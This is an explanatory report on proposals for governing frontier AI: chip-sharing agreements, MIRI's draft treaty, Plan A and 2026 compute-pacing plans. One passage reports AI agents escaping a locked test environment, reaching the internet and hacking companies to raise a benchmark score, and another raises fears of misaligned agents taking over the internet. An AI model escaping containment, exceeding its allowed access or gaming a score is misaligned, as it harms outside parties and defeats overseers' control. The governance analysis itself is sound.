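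The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the requirement has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years' time would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, withdrawing permission they had already given.

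In one respect, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them and then ignore its suppliers.

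### Chips for countries that accept inspection

In September 2024 Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement and an international AI agency that would set safety standards and check whether companies and data centres met them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. This rule copies Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the nuclear material that can be exported to countries without inspections. A country that lost its compliant status could regain it by meeting the standards again.

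To qualify, a government would have to regulate its frontier developers and track its advanced chips. Belfield expects the tracking to start with a registry built from reports by six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Random audits would follow, and later chips might have slower links to one another.

The agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China. Like the IAEA, it would have to both spread a technology and prevent its misuse, so it would also help members with skills and computing infrastructure. The governments that control chip production, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would hold the real power to withhold chips.

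Small-scale computing would mostly be exempt. By Belfield's figures, the chips covered are less than 1% of all high-end chips. The agreement would barely affect a university in a compliant country, but a university whose government refused to join might be unable to buy a large cluster.

Belfield acknowledges that critics could see the agreement as another unfair division between countries that are allowed a dangerous technology and countries that are not. He answers that strict export controls already exist and will continue, so the agreement at least offers a way out of them. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. With Biden's country quotas gone, Poland and Switzerland would be accepting inspections in return for chips they can already buy. Malaysia might still prefer published conditions to case-by-case decisions in Washington.

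Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, outlined a similar plan, "Chips for Peace", two months before Belfield. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan as an alliance of countries committed to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members. The United States and its allies would lead it, regulate their own frontier companies, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

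O'Keefe's outline makes it one of the members' main commitments to share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. This gives a poorer country a better claim than a right to buy chips would, because it may not be able to afford them. But the commitment is worth little until someone specifies how much will be shared and in what form, and the outline is a framework for negotiations rather than a treaty text.

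### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, therefore want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

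The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. An ordinary public cluster can pass 10²² FLOP in under two hours, so its operator would need to know what each large project was doing.

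The technical body that runs the treaty could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considered safe, even above 10²⁴. In an emergency, it could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days. A two-month university project could therefore start within the limits and exceed them before it finished.

The draft would also require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. A university department with two standard eight-chip servers would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all of them under the rule. The department could still own the machines but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The draft treats a cluster of 16 H100s as safe to leave unmonitored because it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

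Owners of existing models could keep running them under the ban, with further training limited to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models. The ban would therefore preserve their owners' lead, which is the main complaint of critics who call such limits technology denial. Even Switzerland's Apertus took almost seven times the limit for new models.

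The draft's research rules would also affect academics by restricting work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training AI across scattered computers, and on designing better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the technical body banned outright. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

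Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They argue that without a ban, efficiency gains would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and no government could acceptably monitor such computers. This follows from their premises, but the ban would heavily burden universities. Academics with few chips often compete by finding ways to get better results from less computing power, and the ban covers that work.

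### Two votes for the whole world

An Executive Council would govern MIRI's treaty. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. The draft describes the council as emulating the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members. Other countries could suggest amendments and might be invited to some discussions. An amendment would bind everyone as soon as the council's members agreed on it.

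In return for these limits, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would normally be forbidden. Outsiders could also have trouble buying ordinary advanced processors, because the draft requires authorisation for those sales too. The articles do not create a fund or require anyone to provide chips or models, although Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible reward and pooled resources as an earlier step. Most of what a smaller country gains by joining is exemption from a trade ban that the treaty creates. The treaty's protection from superintelligence would also be very valuable if MIRI is right about the danger, but the country would receive it even if it left joining to others.

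Members could act against a country that refused to join if there were credible evidence that it was trying to develop superintelligence. They could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or let inspectors disable them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable rule, and North Korea built nuclear weapons after withdrawing from it.

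This combination makes the limit hard to break, but governments could easily lose the benefit. A smaller government would have no vote on whether it could keep using its own machines, and it could not take them with it if it left the treaty over a disagreement.

### Plan A and a slower race

The fourth design allows much more AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which earlier wrote the AI 2027 scenario, offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. During the delay other developers catch up, so companies in more countries have frontier AI.

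Plan A treats research in almost the opposite way from MIRI's draft. It requires developers to publish their training methods, so a leading company can't keep a discovery to itself. Most of its rules apply to what people do with very large clusters. A university could study, teach and build on the newest techniques, but it could not download the newest models because the plan bans further releases of advanced open-weight models.

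The two governments would monitor nearly all AI computing, and each could destroy the other's data centres. As with nuclear deterrence, this threat is meant to keep either country from breaking the deal. A body called the Consortium would steer AI development, and each country's influence in it would depend on its bargaining power. A country without frontier AI would have little bargaining power until its own companies caught up.

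| Design | Who governs | What a country without frontier AI gives up | What it receives | Who can withhold it | What a university or small firm may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | An agency, probably of US allies | Unregulated frontier training and untracked advanced chips | The right to buy advanced chips, with some technical help | Governments that control chip production | Nearly all work below the frontier |
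| Chips for Peace | An alliance led by the US and its allies | Unregulated frontier development and free dealings with non-members | Shared benefits, amount and form undecided | The leading members | Work below the frontier |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China, each with a veto | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, some AI research, and unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s | Permission to buy chips | Either the US or China | Train up to 10²² FLOP freely, run existing models and do applied research |
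| Plan A | A Consortium weighted by bargaining power | New advanced open-weight models and unmonitored computing | Published methods and time to catch up | In practice, the US and China | Use the published research, but not download the newest models |

### Chips, models or money

None of the four designs specifies how much access a country would get in exchange for its consent. In a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis and colleagues compare the main ways of sharing AI's benefits: resources such as chips, access to models, and money. These methods differ most in how much freedom they give the recipient and how easily the giver can stop sharing.

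| Form of payment | What the recipient can do with it | Whether the giver can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Train, adapt and run its own models | Only with difficulty, unless the chips contain controls |
| Time on a foreign cloud | The same, on someone else's machines | At once |
| Access to a company's model | Use the model, and perhaps adapt it within limits | At once |
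| Open-weight models | Run and modify them on its own or rented chips | Never |
| Money | Buy anything, including things unrelated to AI | Only payments not yet made |

Subsidised access to models would reach people fastest, because it requires no new data centre in the recipient country. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A discount would help, but prices have been falling quickly anyway, and a government has little reason to accept limits in return for cheap models if they would reach its country without a treaty.

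Recipients can spend money on what they know they need, but rich countries have a poor record of keeping promises to give it. The UN asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that. In 2019 O'Keefe and others proposed a "Windfall Clause" under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any enormous future profits. Recipients would have to trust companies to honour the commitment when it became most expensive.

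Chips suit countries that want to develop models for local languages or build an industry, but they are of little use without engineers, data and electricity. Offering chips in exchange for accepting limits can also undermine those limits, because a country that receives enough chips may decide it can compete at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI races in which sharing technology intensifies competition.

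According to the study, benefit sharing can also become coercion if a powerful state imposes new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax them in return for concessions. MIRI's draft comes close to this because it closes the chip market to outsiders and treats access as a reason to join. Belfield's agreement has the same problem wherever it would extend controls to countries that can now buy freely. Governments already under controls would gain access by joining, while the others would be making concessions to keep access they already had.

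### Why chips are the hardest promise to keep

Of the benefits a treaty can offer in exchange for limits, chips give a country the most independence, which also makes them the hardest to restrict later. A government with its own cluster and engineers can keep running the cluster after its supplier objects. If it starts a forbidden training run, the supplier can refuse to sell it newer chips, but that takes years to have much effect.

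A supplier who wants a faster remedy has to arrange it before delivery. Belfield discusses chips that slow down or stop unless the owner regularly receives a new electronic permission. MIRI's team suggests, as an optional addition, that the United States and China could install switches to shut off each other's clusters. With controls like these, a country that owned its machines could be almost as dependent as one that rented them. Dennis and colleagues warn that outside controls could undermine the self-determination that sharing is meant to support.

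Slower links between chips are a partial solution. They would let a government run models for its hospitals and schools on its own hardware without letting it train a frontier model. They would do less for universities that want to train large models, and safety advocates would still worry about how much a capable model can do when it runs on many chips.

A treaty could also let someone other than the supplier decide whether to refuse access. Since 2019 the IAEA has held a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal suppliers cut them off for political reasons. A reserve of AI chips would soon be obsolete, but an international agency could guarantee computing time from data centres in several countries and decide publicly when to suspend it. The United States and China would have to give up some control for that guarantee to work, and neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A requires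 them to.

How much a country can demand also depends on what it could do without a treaty. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford University, argues that mid-sized economies could pool their chips and researchers to build competitive frontier models within a few years, but would probably need much more investment to keep up after that. MIRI's draft would forbid such a project, so these countries could ask for a lot in return for giving it up. A country such as Malawi has no such alternative. Ordinary bargaining would therefore give the most to the countries that need it least, unless negotiators set aside a share for the poorest.

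### Who settles a dispute under Plan A?

The AI Futures Project describes in detail how the United States and China would monitor each other's computing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half of an agreement, because the project wrote almost nothing about how the two governments would decide what people may do with the computing.

The critic's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI systems that keep learning on the job. The method could be extremely valuable, but it would make safety tests less reliable, since a model could change after passing them. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, trade threats and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

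Whoever wins such an argument also decides which companies lose a valuable product. Because Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, it also leaves open how AI's gains will be divided. The critic compares Plan A with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce different results than power alone would. The United States and China would find it hard to accept any rule that gave other countries the deciding vote, but without one, smaller members of the Consortium have little protection.

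One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited the critic to propose a better system, and argued that public research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The reply is a fair defence of Plan A as a description of how events might go, but a weaker argument for signing it, because each government would be making much of its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would settle their first serious disagreement.

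The critic doubts that deterrence would work as well as it has with nuclear weapons. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but to learn that an AI project had become dangerous, governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. One side might also destroy the other's data centres for an unrelated advantage, for example if its own economy depended less on AI.

Friedman argues more broadly in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Plan A also requires declarations and hardware changes covering about 99% of the world's AI computing, and many of the systems needed don't exist yet.

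The critics also question whether China would want the deal. China leads the United States in areas including batteries, robots and electricity, and may not believe that a lag of several months in AI threatens its survival. The author replied that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to agree, so the United States could become more willing if China gained ground. This is plausible, but both countries would sign at the same time only if each saw enough danger in continuing the race.

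Plan A would make most AI use readable by government monitors, a concern for countries that fear foreign surveillance. According to the critic, it reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about 0.6% of today's capacity, for consumer services that guarantee to keep no record of what people type. A further allowance would come with a weaker guarantee. Asked about this, the author said Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. Dropping that ban would remove open-source developers' main objection.

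Another participant in the discussion objected that the United States and China could adopt the parts of Plan A that serve them and leave out all the protections for everyone else, since they would not need anyone else's help to enforce what remained. The author answered that every rival plan has the same weakness, and that Plan A at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how developers train it. A promise of chips or money to smaller countries would be just as easy to leave out, unless those countries had something the two powers needed.

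## Proposals to slow frontier AI and the reaction to them, 2026

In 2023, Sam Altman proposed licences that would have determined who could build frontier models. In 2026, people inside the leading companies began asking how fast those companies should build them. That changed the argument about access, because a company can slow down without giving up any chips, by devoting fewer of them to making its models more capable.

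### A request from inside the companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training, and Sam Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt.

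A week later, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

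In September Anthropic's chief executive turned the request into a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers.

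Amodei proposed that each frontier company first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. It announced in October that staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

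On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a looser, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Anthropic went further on November 30 and postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Anthropic will also test a 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities.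 It wants a legal limit of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement (Radar Digital, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*, 2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published with the delay, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

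A six-week delay by one company gives its competitors six weeks to catch up. Anthropic itself had argued that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider deliberation (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

### Moving compute from research to customers

The most detailed proposal was *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute and to use a smaller share of it to make models more capable.

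A company would first log every job run on its chips, recording the chip type, user and number of hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then use staff and AI classifiers to sort the jobs by purpose. "Capabilities" work would include training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms, and producing or filtering data. Work that made models both safer and more capable would also count as capabilities work.

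The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial filings or a regulation with stronger penalties.

They illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

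| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100% because some customer service produces data that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen count that part as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before the change and 20% after it.

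Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that humans lose control of its progress. The estimate depends on how fast AI would have advanced without the limit and how much the permitted work would still advance capabilities.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* modelled a tighter rule, under which at least 70% of compute would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research. The group based the rate of progress without the rule on the median forecasts of two of its researchers. It assumed that the rule would start once AI could fully automate software engineering, and that the safety research would help capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would.

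A simpler calculation gives a result close to a year for the 15% limit. Suppose the imaginary company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's. Its capabilities research would get back to its old amount of compute after:

ln(0.64 ÷ 0.15) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 1.2 years

This estimate ignores AI's own growing contribution to research, which could make the real delay longer or shorter. Limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research also doesn't fix the amount of research. After 1.2 years the company would be doing as much as before, and the amount would keep rising as it bought more chips.

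Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty.

### What outsiders would get

If the company in the example had a million H100-equivalents, the change would reduce the number used for capabilities research from 640,000 to 190,000 and increase the number serving customers from 190,000 to 510,000, or 2.7 times as many. Unlike a quota on chip production, the limit would not reduce the supply of chips, because it applies only to one use of compute inside a few firms.

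The exemption for customers is partly meant to help outsiders. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition partly because outside access "spreads power and information about model capabilities".

It also makes the idea easier for companies to accept, since they can earn money from the chips they take away from research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might make such a shift. Leicht adds that cynics might see this as Meta playing to its strengths, because it has been better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

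Using more chips to serve customers would help a health ministry or a start-up that wants to use a good model. It would help a university that wants to train one much less, because "serving customers" means running the company's own models for them. The company would still own all the chips. The 190,000 it kept for capabilities research could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days, while the 5,000-chip public cluster described earlier would need 579 days.

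Prices might not fall much either. With 2.7 times the capacity, a company would have a reason to charge less, but it could also keep the price the same and let its models reason for longer. Longer reasoning would help a software firm with a hard problem more than a school in Malawi that cannot afford the subscription.

Other proposals would leave more for outsiders. Under the AI Futures Project's August plan, a company could meet the 25% requirement by publishing its safety research, including most of the code, or by donating the compute to outside safety non-profits. For the company with a million H100-equivalents, that would be 250,000, about 50 times the initial capacity of the NAIRR pilot. The group would start at a lower share, perhaps 5%, still ten times the pilot's initial capacity. But the donations would go to safety research, so a biologist or a developer of translation software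 would get none of the compute.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (June 2026) proposes both a hard cap and a progressive tax on a company's internal research compute. A government could spend the tax revenue on public clusters. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes waiting until automated AI research passes a danger threshold, and then giving companies incentives to move compute and talent to new applications or to safety.

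Anthropic's waiting period appears closer to a deployment lag, under which a company may do AI research only with models that have reached a certain age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) slightly prefer a limit on compute because it slows research immediately, but they would ideally combine the two. The AI Futures Project expects that a lag would let the public use new models before companies use them for their own AI research. Companies often use them first today, so outsiders would gain an unusual advantage, though they would not gain any chips.

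| Proposal | What it slows | What people outside the company could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's limit | Research that improves capabilities | More capacity for customers |
| AI Futures Project's August plan | The same | More capacity for customers, and published safety research or donated compute |
| June cap and tax | Research inside AI companies | Revenue that a government could spend on public compute |
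| IFP's conditional plan | Risky automated research, once it passes a threshold | New applications or more safety work |
| A deployment lag | AI research that uses the newest models | Earlier use of new models than the developer's own researchers |

### Companies that reach the frontier later

Dean and Larsen include an appendix on how to limit their scheme to frontier companies. This limit would spare universities and small developers, but a growing company could eventually cross any boundary regulators set.

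A limit on shares would force such a company to shrink its research just when it had become good enough to compete. Suppose a newcomer has 50,000 H100-equivalents and uses 90% of them, or 45,000, for capabilities research because it doesn't yet have many customers. A 19% limit would cut that to 9,500, while the established company in the example kept 190,000.

The problem would be worse for developers of open-weight models. Their users often run the models on their own machines or rent them from other companies, so the developer serves fewer customers itself. An established company could satisfy the limit by selling more subscriptions, but an open-weight developer might have to leave chips idle, rent them out or change its business. A fixed allowance of research compute for every company would be better for newcomers than a percentage. It would also let more companies do frontier research,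 which people worried about a race may not want.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

Some politicians welcomed the July statement. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, supported it and called for mandatory rules on national security, infrastructure and biological risks.

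Trump was less receptive to the international part. He hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September, and Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline can help after an accident, but it doesn't assure either government that the other has slowed down. The signatories of the July statement had hoped their own government would help arrange that assurance.

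At the BRICS summit that month, Xi proposed an open-source AI network for developing economies. He offered them access to AI without asking them to accept a limit. The American pacing proposals would restrain frontier developers but did not promise other countries any compute. A government that mainly wants usable AI would find the Chinese offer easier to accept, though it would still lack the chips to train its own models.

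At a Security Council session in September, developing states asked for a say in making the rules for AI. In Geneva two months earlier, the Group of 77 had mostly asked for finance, technology and help with computing. The Security Council is an awkward place to seek influence, since the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. But a say in the rules matters more if governments start to control the pace of AI development. Somebody would have to decide when it was safe enough to resume frontier development, and countries waiting for better medical or farming tools would have to accept that decision.

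None of the companies' measures gives a role to a country without a leading frontier developer. Amodei's second step involves companies and governments in democracies. India and Brazil are democracies, so they might have a place in the talks, but without a leading frontier developer they might have little to offer in exchange for concessions.

### Open-source developers and academics

The July statement followed another open letter, whose signatories supported open-weight models and defended learning from existing technologies and building on them. Simon Willison (2026), an open-source developer, noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open-weight models, but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

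Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. A company that wants to slow the frontier and also stop others from distilling its models would be asking open-source developers to believe both that it was really slowing down and that it wasn't using the delay to protect its lead. Anthropic can reasonably reply that large-scale distillation can also reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Still, a rule against distillation would hold back harmless developers too, unless regulators could tell them apart from dangerous ones.

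Academics disagreed about Amodei's motives. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, distrusted the plan, although he believed Amodei meant what he wrote. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise its promises when they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. An evaluator who sits among much better-paid company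 staff may also hope to join them.

Anthropic's measures in November address part of this criticism. Amodei asked Congress to put embedded evaluators and speed limits into law, and delaying its next model puts Anthropic at a disadvantage in a close race. But the company delayed the model voluntarily and chose how long the delay would last and what work would continue during it, so Karpf's worry about companies writing their own rules still applies until a legislature sets the terms.

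### Would a slowdown let others catch up?

A slower leader is easier to catch only if its followers don't slow down with it. If speed means the number of years of ordinary progress that a developer makes in one calendar year, then:

gap after t years = gap now − (follower's speed − leader's speed) × t

Suppose a follower is one year behind and moves at speed 1, while pacing reduces the leader's speed to 0.5. The follower catches up in two years. But if half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, its speed drops to 0.75 and it needs four years. A follower that gets all its progress by copying never catches up.

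The AI Futures Project expects copying to matter a great deal. It argues that pacing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. The group sees this as a reason to pace, because it makes a slowdown less risky for the United States. By the same reasoning, much of the extra time would be of little use to an open-source developer who learns from published models.

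Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if governments delay only large training runs, companies will keep discovering better methods that they cannot yet use at full scale. Those methods could spread to other developers during the delay. Lifland sees this as a danger and wants to slow the discoveries too, although many latecomers would see that spread as their best chance to catch up.

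Even a follower that makes its own discoveries needs a lot of compute. In the example, the leader uses 190,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research after the change. To match that, a company outside the limit that spent 64% of its compute on such research would need about 300,000 in total, down from a million before the change. Pacing would therefore make it much easier for the next few companies to compete, but it would not bring a national programme to the frontier. India expects to have 62,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were H100s used only for frontier research, the leader would still have three times as many for capabilities research.

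Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, shows why American officials might accept a slowdown without giving up their country's advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack considers this more important than the country's research lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The United States could use part of its lead for safety and security, keep its research compute at perhaps twice China's, and still move ahead.

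Parrack's calculation is a good argument for pacing from Washington's point of view. It is much less encouraging for other countries, because the gap in hardware is what would let the United States slow down without being overtaken. If China could not overtake a slower United States, a country with a few thousand chips certainly could not. Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might reduce overall speed only slightly, since safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release. In that case, latecomers would gain hardly any time.

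Countries far from the frontier could benefit from a slowdown even without catching up. They would have more time to train engineers, expand their power supply and adapt existing models before better ones made that work obsolete. Universities could study each generation of models for longer, and Leicht argues that slower progress would give institutions and cyber defenders time to respond. These gains depend on someone paying for the engineers and power lines during the delay, and none of the pacing proposals sets aside money for them.

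Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and in November he still wanted to maintain export controls. He does not present pacing as a way for others to catch up. Followers could take advantage of a slowdown by buying more chips and learning from the leaders' models. Export controls would restrict chip purchases by China and several other countries, and the crackdown on distillation that Anthropic wants would restrict learning from the leaders' models.
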